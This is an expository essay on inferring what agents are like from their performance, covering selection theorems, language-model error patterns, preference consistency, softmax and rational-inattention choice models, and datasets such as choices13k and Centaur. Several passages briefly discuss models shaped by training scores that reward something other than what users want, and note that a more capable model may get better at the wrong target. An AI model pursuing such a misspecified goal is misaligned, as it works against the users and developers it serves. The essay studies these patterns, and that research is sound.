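The arguments about money pumps and markets are both attempts to infer what an agent is like from how well it performs. In 2021 Wentworth proposed turning this into a general research programme by looking for selection theorems, which are proofs that any agent that performs well enough in a specified range of environments must have certain features. Such theorems could apply to evolution, markets and the training of machines, since all three select for what performs well.

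Thornley checked a list of coherence theorems, which are supposed to establish that an agent will waste resources unless it maximizes expected utility, and found that none of them does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from axioms but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which are money pumps for beliefs, show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate probability theory can be led into bets that lose whatever happens, but they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify these assumptions, but they rest on further ones, such as that the agent does not use the memory rule.

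In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But a fixed response can sometimes control a system perfectly well. If an agent succeeds by always doing the same thing, we can't infer anything from its success about what it knows.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this by specifying the tasks. The agent bets yes or no on whether a certain event will follow a certain series of actions. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. If the event has probability p, the regret is

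regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½|

and w is the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet. When p is 0.8, m is 0.3, and an agent that bets wrongly 10% of the time has a regret of 7.5%. When p is 0.52, even an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of less than 8%. Low regret therefore rules out mistakes about events that are clearly likely or unlikely, but not about events that are close to a coin toss.

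The formula also implies that some agents need a memory. Suppose an animal comes to a fork that always looks the same. The left path leads to water 80% of the time if it rained yesterday and 20% of the time if it didn't. An animal that remembers the rain can bet correctly 80% of the time. One that doesn't must bet with the same probabilities on both kinds of day, so if the two kinds are equally common, it is right only half the time. Its regret is 37.5%. Any animal that does better must retain some trace of yesterday's weather, though the theorem doesn't determine what form the trace takes.

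When the agent can see the full state of its environment, an observer can infer its estimates from its bets. Suppose the agent bets on whether an action will succeed more than k times in 100 attempts. If it bets yes when k is 60 and no when k is 80, it evidently expects about 70 successes. Its estimates must match the true probabilities more closely as the bets cover more attempts and as its regret falls. A bet on a single attempt shows only whether the agent thinks success is more likely than not, so an agent can perform well on one-step tasks without an accurate model.

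Earlier theorems from 2024 and 2025 by Jonathan Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent does well even in the worst case, never chooses at random and sees its environment fully. Nayebi's results require only good average performance, allow random choices and cover environments the agent sees only partly. This brings the theory closer to real agents, which nearly always fail at something.

The conclusions apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on yesterday's rain, an animal that ignores it can still have zero regret. Its first errors will appear when rain begins to matter, and an observer who knows which tasks shaped the animal can predict where they will occur. The observer cannot use the theorem to predict what the animal will do there, because selection has not constrained its behaviour in those cases.

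### From a better strategy to its selection

A proof that another strategy would do better does not show that selection will produce it. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Whether markets, evolution or training will produce agents with such preferences also depends on how those processes work. For markets, Blume and Easley's theorem specifies both how wealth moves between traders and who ends up with it.

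*Agency and Coherence* tries to show how selection could make simple organisms consistent. It imagines a population that starts with random reflexes. Some individuals turn one situation into another and back again, while others never undo their own work and so reach useful situations more often. Selection then favours the second group. But a reader objects in a comment on the essay that consistency may make an agent slower. For example, a consistent agent might take one unit of time per step, while a careless one takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The careless agent wins a race whenever it makes no mistakes, and its chance of making none is 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5%, over 68 steps and just under 50% over 69. Selection for speed will therefore favour the careless agent on tasks of 68 steps or fewer.

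The same commenter adds that a consistent agent can exploit inconsistent ones only if it can evolve. The same limit applies to the market with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.58. A trader who believed 0.5 would take over that market, but nobody holds this belief. Blume and Easley note that prices can then stay wrong forever, even though every condition for selection is met.

For some problems, no ideal agent is available to compete. Such an agent would beat every fast program at Camara's fruit puzzle, but if P ≠ NP, nobody can build one that always finishes in time. Competition among the programs that do finish in time may then favour one that violates the axioms.

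## Artificial systems whose errors are shaped by training

If limited resources and selection give errors their structure, they should do so in machines too. Large language models are a useful test because their developers choose what training rewards. A language model takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next word is, using billions of numbers called parameters, which start at random values. A computer runs the model on text from the internet, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After many rounds, the model predicts such text well. Training differs from natural selection, which depends on useful variants arising by chance, because the computer calculates which changes will help.

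Developers usually add further training stages. In one, people rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly. In another, the model learns to solve problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Developers call the result a reasoning model.

An error can therefore come from human text that the model learned to imitate, from a limit on what it can compute, or from a training score that rewards something other than what users want. These sources overlap, since the first stage of training rewards imitation, but they produce different patterns of error. If the model is copying people, people should make the same mistake. If it lacks computation, the mistake should become rarer when it has longer to reason. If the training score is responsible, the mistake should appear where behaviour that scored well in training gives the wrong answer. In *(Ir)rationality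 in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) emphasize the score. In their view, language models seem irrational because people judge them by standards that differ from their training goals.

### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training score to predict, before testing, that a system trained to predict internet text should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. A biologist might reason the same way about Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and remember places better than related jays that rely less on stored food.

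One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

Accuracy was also higher on common tasks than on rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the 12-place one. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

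A model decoding a message can favor a fluent wrong answer over the right one. Suppose it reads the coded letters imperfectly, so that they seem to fit the right answer 20 times as well as a rival sentence, but the rival is 100 times as common in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the right answer has only a one-in-six chance. If the two sentences were equally common, its chance would be 20 in 21.

These errors are structured because their frequency depends on how likely the correct answer is, whereas random noise with the same overall error rate would affect likely and unlikely answers equally. They also don't look like copied human mistakes, since a person who can decode a message by counting back 13 letters can also count back 12. Both shifts take the same number of steps, so the training objective explains the difference in accuracy better than limited computation does.

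Limited computation still affects the size of the error. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests. For example, the model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

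The gap returned on harder versions. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote much longer chains of reasoning for the rarer versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, though its accuracy on both was nearly the same. Extra computation can evidently make up for some unfamiliarity. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and o1-preview, so these results are better evidence of the kind of error than of how large it is now. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running code, whose accuracy doesn't depend on how common an answer is.

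### From training to use

Rare ciphers expose a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to measure the effect of such differences on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. If the agent takes action a in situation s, its loss at that step is

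Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a).

Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy, and a° is the action with the highest Q\* in that state. The loss from taking action a is Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a). R is the expected sum of these losses over a whole task in actual use, and R̂ is the average sum over the training runs. The rational risk gap is |R − R̂|.

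Suppose a delivery robot lost an average of two points per trip in training and loses nine in use, so its gap is seven. Another robot that loses nine in both settings has a gap of zero, although it chooses no better in use than the first. R therefore measures the distance from rational action, and the gap is the error in estimating that distance from training results.

Qian and colleagues split the gap into an extrinsic part, caused by changes in the environment, and an intrinsic part, caused by how well the agent generalizes from a limited number of training runs. They prove that the extrinsic part is at most

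L × H × D₁ + L × (K + 1) × H² × D₂.

H is the number of steps in the task. D₁ is the distance between the starting situations in training and in use, and D₂ is the distance between the effects of actions in the two settings. L and K limit how sharply values and situations respond to such changes. Doubling the length of a task quadruples the second term. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual harm may be much smaller.

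The experiments used one standard learning algorithm, a deep Q-network, in two small simulated worlds: a taxi on a grid and a walker beside a cliff. As the theory suggested, changes in the environment after training made the agents less rational, while training in varied environments helped. The test is modest, since researchers can calculate the best policy in a grid world but rarely know it for the tasks people give to language models.

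The measure also judges each action separately, which Qian and colleagues call a "local and immediate" view. Suppose the path along a cliff takes 10 steps and a safer path takes 14. Each step loses one point and a fall loses 100. A walker that slips once in every hundred steps near the edge loses about 20 points on average along the cliff and 14 on the safer path. If the best policy never slips, the measure still records a four-point loss for taking the safer path, even though that path is the right choice for this walker by the standard of bounded optimality.

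### Consistency of preferences

A loss can only be measured against a goal, and it is unclear whether language models have stable goals of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of such goals in the choices of 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

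They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the coin-flipping agent. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to the expected utility of their prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

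GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of the same 11 countries on a rating scale. When the scale had four points and no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth point meaning "No preference", it chose that point for every pair.

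This result makes the exchange rate a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do when it is free to treat people equally. The model's forced choices can still be consistent, because an agent can break ties the same way every time without creating a cycle. The neutral answer is not necessarily more genuine, since human raters probably approve of a model that values all lives equally.

Khan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

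A stricter test is whether the rankings affect anything besides answers to more preference questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low.

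| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges were other language models that didn't see the promises. The appeal for effort improved the work, so the models could do better, but promising an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. Disbelief in the imaginary sponsor can't fully explain this, because harmful outcomes presented in the same way did make the work worse. A person who ranks prizes consistently may also work no harder for the better one, but inferring motives from choices is much less safe for these models than for people.

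Models can also be inconsistent when they give numbers instead of choosing. If a model values one flat at $1,500 a month and another at $1,400, it should accept $100 a month as compensation for taking the second. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a test of this kind and concludes that the models' average judgments do not fit a single stable utility in dollars. A model can therefore have few cycles in its pairwise choices even if its answers do not all follow one scale of value.

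### Systematic and inconsistent failures

When a model fails at a long task, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with the bias-variance split, taking the variation from repeated runs of one fixed model. They define

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with each term added up over all the questions in a set.

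Suppose two models each repair an average of 50 out of 100 software bugs, and each repair scores 1 and each failure 0. The first model always repairs the same 50 bugs. Its errors never vary, so its error-incoherence is zero. The second has a 50% chance of repairing each bug on any attempt. Its average score on each bug is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target of 1, so its squared bias is 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25. Variance therefore makes up half of its total error, and its error-incoherence is 50%.

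Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, the models' errors were more inconsistent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. For instance, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

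Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

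Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so a greater share of their remaining error was inconsistent.

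Limited computation plausibly explains much of this. Small deviations accumulate over a long chain of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Someone who knows the task and the length of the attempt can predict how inconsistent the errors will be, but not which wrong answer will come next.

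Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their measure, error-incoherence, can be high even for a model that rarely fails. When every bug has the same chance of repair and a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that repairs each bug 90% of the time scores 90% because there is no bug on which it always fails. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts mostly avoids this problem because their accuracy was similar.

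The tasks also had clear targets that the researchers judged to match what training was meant to reward. If a developer rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model may get better at doing it. Hägele and colleagues expect bias from a badly specified training goal to dominate as other errors shrink. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the systematic errors that such a goal would produce.

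### Playing games

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but a player facing a predictable opponent does better by finding the pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people who had played 300-round games against simple programs. Each model played 20 games against each of 15 programs, with instructions based on those the people had received.

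Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against programs with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually won about as often. No player did much better than chance against the most complex of these programs. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on. The researchers suspect that it could not use a long record of moves, which would be an error of limited computation.

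AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs, then searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program for predicting people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move follows another, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table.

The difference matters against an opponent that rotates through rock, paper and scissors nine times in ten. The opponent plays all three equally often, so counting how often each move appears doesn't help predict the next one, but a player who tracks which move follows which can win about 90% of rounds. The program for people also records which replies have worked after each pair of moves, so it can still learn to beat this opponent.

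Programs fitted to people predicted the language models less well, and vice versa. People's errors seem to reflect a limit on how much they tracked, which the stronger models did not share. But the programs are only hypotheses about how the players chose, and the one for people describes an average player, while an expert might track much more.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a broader explanation. People depart from the standard solution of a game because they must work it out with limited computation, whereas a language model retrieves the solution from textbooks in its training data. Teo surveys 15 studies and finds that models usually share more fairly, cooperate more or play closer to the theoretical solution than people do.

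Not all of these findings fit the explanation that models retrieve solutions where people compute them. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the textbook solution is to defect. In a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Training on human ratings might explain this better, if raters prefer cooperative answers. Teo proposes several tests, including whether a model's behaviour stays the same when the game is reworded, but has not yet established the retrieval explanation.

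### Errors that resemble human ones

Some errors resemble human ones. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose an agent values a sum due in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24, because it values them at $309 and $294. If it can choose again after 24 months, it will take the $1,000 instead.

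People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, and the hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The most plausible cause is that models imitate human text, because training to predict the next word does not in itself favor getting money sooner. The comparison left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve, so it does not show that every language model discounts like a person.

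Another shared tendency is to repeat a recent move, which psychologists call choice stickiness. The programs that Wang and colleagues found for people, for the Gemini models and for GPT OSS 120B all included it. Models might have copied it from people, but the training score could also produce it, because a word that has just appeared in a text is often likely to appear again.

The source of sensitivity to wording is harder to trace. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which language models responded differently to questions with the same meaning, and reports that existing remedies work only partly or in particular settings. People are sensitive to wording too, so a model could learn this from their writing or their ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's judgments of how harmful equivalent requests were. In one pair about a nuclear reactor, one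 request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing shutdown mechanisms. The raters' judgments shifted with such details, which suggests that they were forming opinions on the spot.

A model trained to satisfy these raters would score best by reproducing their inconsistency. Developers could trace the error by testing the model before and after the rating stage. If wording affects the model's answers before that stage, the cause must be the training text or the model's own limits. An effect that appears only afterwards points to the ratings.

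## Predicting choices with noise models and with structured models

An observer who can't trace an agent's errors to their source may still need to predict them. The usual approach is to model the agent as rational but noisy, so that it chooses better options more often but not always the best one. In the standard version, softmax choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value multiplied by β, a number that sets how strongly value affects the choice. Researchers often use this formula for convenience, but it also follows from an assumption about limited resources.

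### Deriving the softmax rule

Suppose an agent has a default p₀, the probabilities with which it would take each action out of habit. To act differently, it has to process information about the options, which takes time or effort. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, describes this agent as choosing the probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) × D(p‖p₀), where D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)).

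The first sum is the expected value. The relative entropy D measures how far p departs from the default. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of departure. The solution takes four steps.

1. Multiply everything by β, which doesn't move the maximum. The objective becomes Σ p(a)[βU(a) + ln p₀(a) − ln p(a)].
2. Define p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Then βU(a) + ln p₀(a) equals ln Z + ln p\*(a).
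3. Substitute this into the objective, which becomes ln Z − D(p‖p\*).
4. Since Z doesn't depend on p, the agent does best when D(p‖p\*) is zero, which means choosing p = p\*.

The best probabilities are therefore proportional to p₀(a) exp(βU(a)). If the default probabilities are equal, this is plain softmax. The table below applies the formula to three actions.

| Action | Value | Default | Chosen at β = 1 | Chosen at β = 3 |
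|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 40% | 83% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 22% | 6% |

At β = 1, the agent gets an expected value of 0.40, minus a penalty of 0.11 for departing from its default, which leaves about 0.30. Always choosing A would give a value of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.61. As β grows, the agent approaches the ideal of always choosing A, and as β falls towards zero, it returns to its default.

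The agent chooses B over C by five to three, although both are worth nothing. Plain softmax would divide the errors evenly between them. An observer who knows the agent's habits can therefore predict which mistake is more likely.

The exponential form also produces behaviour that economists usually take as a sign of rationality. Bhandari shows that if buyers choose this way and their budget limits them, a rise in a good's price makes them buy less of it on average, even after they receive enough extra income to offset the rise. The proof works for any function U, including one unrelated to what the buyers want. As in Becker's 1962 argument about demand curves, this pattern doesn't establish that anyone is maximizing utility.

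### Rational inattention

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed that people can process only a limited amount of information and choose what to attend to, a theory known as rational inattention. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied it in 2015 to choices from a list of options and arrived at the same formula. Bhandari explains that the default in their version is how often the agent takes each action overall, so the modeller derives it instead of assuming it.

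Suppose an inspector passes or rejects machine parts, 70% of which are sound. A correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and β is 2. The best policy passes 96% of the sound parts and 30% of the faulty ones. Overall, it passes 76% of parts, and this figure is the default. For a faulty part, passing has a weight of 0.76 in the formula and rejecting has a weight of 0.24 × e², or about 1.75, so the chance of passing it is 30%.

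The inspector is wrong 12% of the time overall, mostly by passing faulty parts. If half the parts were faulty, the error rate would still be 12%, but the errors would be split evenly between sound and faulty parts. If 70% of the parts are sound and β is below about 0.85, the inspector should pass everything without looking. An experimenter could test these predictions by changing the share of faulty parts while keeping the parts and the pay the same. A noise model with a fixed slip rate predicts instead that errors will be equally common on both kinds of part in every batch.

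### Where plain softmax fails

Suppose a traveller values a car and a red bus equally and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. Plain softmax now gives each option a probability of one-third, so the car's predicted share falls from 50% to 33%. It would be more sensible to predict that the car keeps its half and the buses split the other half.

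The error arises because the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options. Setting the defaults at one-half for the car and one-quarter for each bus gives the right answer, but the modeller has to know that the buses are interchangeable. Rational inattention gives the same answer without that adjustment. The two buses are always equally good, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart, and adding the second bus leaves the car's share unchanged.

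Plain softmax also can't produce decoy effects, because adding a third option leaves the ratio between the first two unchanged. When Latty and Beekman added a poor third food, the slime moulds' split between the original two shifted from about even to four to one.

Another problem is that noise averages out, while many real errors repeat, as when a model keeps failing on the same software bugs. If each answer to a two-option question has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 attempts will be right 95% of the time. But if a person's rule always fails on the same 30% of questions, repeating the questions won't help, nor will asking other people who learned the same rule. We can't tell the two cases apart from one answer to each question.

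### Inferring how much an agent computed

Softmax also does not account for how hard a good option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent that goes to the orange star in a maze containing an orange and a blue star. In a second maze, the best route to each star is no longer than in the first, but the orange star takes a harder search to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. Softmax uses only the true value of each route, so it gives the same probabilities in both mazes.

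Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the agent runs a search and stops early. The number of steps it takes is its inference budget, which the observer can't see and has to estimate together with the agent's goals. The probability of an action is

P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a, given a search that stops after b steps),

where the sum covers all possible budgets b. Calculating each term separately could take too long. But many search procedures can stop at any point and return their best answer so far, so a single run of 20 steps also produces the answers for all shorter budgets.

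For example, suppose a walker can look 2, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and an observer considers these equally likely. Each maze has a nearby exit and a better one further away. The walker takes the better exit 90% of the time if it is within range and 10% of the time if it isn't. The observer sees the walker take the better exit when it is four steps away and miss it when it is eight steps away. The probability of these two results is 0.81 if the walker looks five steps ahead and 0.09 for each of the other ranges, so the observer should be 82% confident that the walker looks five steps ahead. If the better exit in the next maze is seven steps away, the chance that the walker takes it is 17%. A noise model fitted to the same one success and one failure would predict 50%.

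Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated mazes, a colour game and chess. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The model has to identify the colour from the description, and its budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will use or interpret words. In chess, the model predicts the player's next move. The researchers fitted separate budgets to different groups of games and compared the results with those of models in which a different setting varied between groups.

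| Task | Rival model correct | Budget model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, grouped by players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | 43.6% | 44.2% |

In the mazes and the colour game, the rival model varied the amount of softmax noise. In chess, it varied how much players relied on their first impressions instead of their search. The budget model predicted much better than its rival only in the mazes, where the researchers had used the budget model to generate the behaviour. This shows the method can recover budgets when its assumptions are true. On human data, the budget model predicted about as well as its rivals.

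The estimated budgets are more informative than the accuracy figures. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although the model did not require this. The rival chess model showed a similar but weaker trend. In the colour game, the weakest speakers seemed to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how a listener would understand them. The budget can therefore help someone judge whether a player would benefit from more time, even if it barely improves the prediction of the next move.

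The same approach can represent other limits. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model agents that choose well given what they believe but whose fading memories have distorted those beliefs. For example, a person who has forgotten where they last used their phone may search several unlikely places. In a simulated T-shaped maze, the agent sees an object and must remember it to choose the matching arm. Zhu and colleagues needed fewer than 100 observed steps to estimate how quickly the agent forgot. But their observer knew the maze and the general form of the forgetting, which someone watching a real person would have to guess.

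### Nearly 10,000 choices between gambles

Researchers still disagree about how people choose between gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected enough data to compare whole classes of theories. Their data set covers 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, while the largest earlier set had fewer than 300. The new set is known as choices13k, after a larger version with about 13,000 problems.

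For each class, the researchers used neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that can approximate almost any smooth function. In the expected-utility class, for example, the network could learn any utility curve but had to multiply utilities by the stated probabilities and add the results. The table shows how often each model predicted the majority choice on problems left out of its training.

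| Class of theory | What the network could learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | A utility curve and a curve of decision weights | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use each | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent | Any smooth rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. The top and bottom rows differ by 3.4 percentage points, or about 330 problems. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 published theories, none of which did better than their version of prospect theory.

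The context-dependent network predicts well but doesn't explain what people are doing. The researchers therefore looked for problems where its predictions differed most from those of the simpler theories. These included problems in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and problems with a likely loss on one side and great uncertainty on the other. They then built the mixture of theories, which is almost as accurate as the network and much easier to interpret.

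The mixture has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse. It also has two probability-weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that exaggerates small ones. The features of both gambles determine how much weight each curve gets. If people do switch between curves, experiments with different gambles should find different degrees of loss aversion, as the conflicting studies of loss aversion do.

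The best model depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier studies had used, theories designed by researchers usually predicted better than the networks. Cumulative prospect theory also predicted better than original prospect theory on small samples, but slightly worse on the full set. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have kept their theories simple because they had too little data to support more complex ones. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) again found that a neural network predicted choices better than the leading theories, using more than 90,000 decisions across more than 2,400 games.

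A theory can also compensate for scarce data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, trained a network first on artificial choices generated by an existing psychological theory, then on real ones. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, applied this method to a laboratory data set with only 150 problems. On new problems, the network's squared error was about half that of the theory alone. Networks trained only on the small data set fitted its noise and failed on other data.

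### Noise from the participants

Thomas and colleagues also asked whether choices13k describes people in general or only its participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. If a network has learned how people choose, it should also predict choices in the laboratory. The table gives squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems held back from training.

| Model | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
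|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Each network did much better on its own kind of data. The differences were largest when one gamble was clearly better than the other. In such problems, the share of participants who chose the better gamble usually lay between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

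Thomas and colleagues could explain much of this difference with two noise parameters. They assumed that 28% of the online participants guessed at random, and that the others chose like laboratory participants but less decisively, with the logarithm of their odds multiplied by 0.62. Suppose 95% of laboratory participants choose a certain gamble, odds of 19 to 1. The less decisive group would then choose it 86% of the time, and the random guessers would lower the predicted online share to 76%.

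This correction removed more than half of the gap between the two networks' errors on online choices. A flexible network trained on choices13k may therefore be learning, in part, how often online participants don't pay attention. The same correction made predictions of laboratory choices much worse, so the extra noise seems specific to the online sample.

The researchers also tried a standard method that explains a network's predictions by measuring how much each input contributes. It didn't clearly recover features that psychologists already knew to be important, such as which gamble is more likely to pay more. Someone had to propose and test the idea of inattentive participants.

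### Centaur, a model of many experiments

All these models cover a single kind of decision. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model for many kinds. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments in words, including tests of memory, learning, planning and risky choice. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict those choices. The new model, Centaur, keeps Llama's original parameters and adds 0.15% more.

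Binz and colleagues score a model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to people's choices. The table converts these scores back into probabilities, so a higher figure means a better prediction. The specialized models are theories that psychologists designed for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Specialized models | Llama without the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 57% | 56% |
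| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| A learning task with three options | 66% | 38% | 54% |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In the second test, people flew on magic carpets instead of travelling in spaceships, but the task was the same. In the third, people learned by experience which of three options gave the highest reward. The specialized model did little better on this test than guessing, which would score 33%, so Centaur's lead may be large because the specialized model was weak. The training data had also included similar tasks with two options and with more than three.

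Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete whole experiments, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In one learning task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, its runs reproduced the mix of learning strategies found among participants. In economic games, it predicted people's choices 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. This suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

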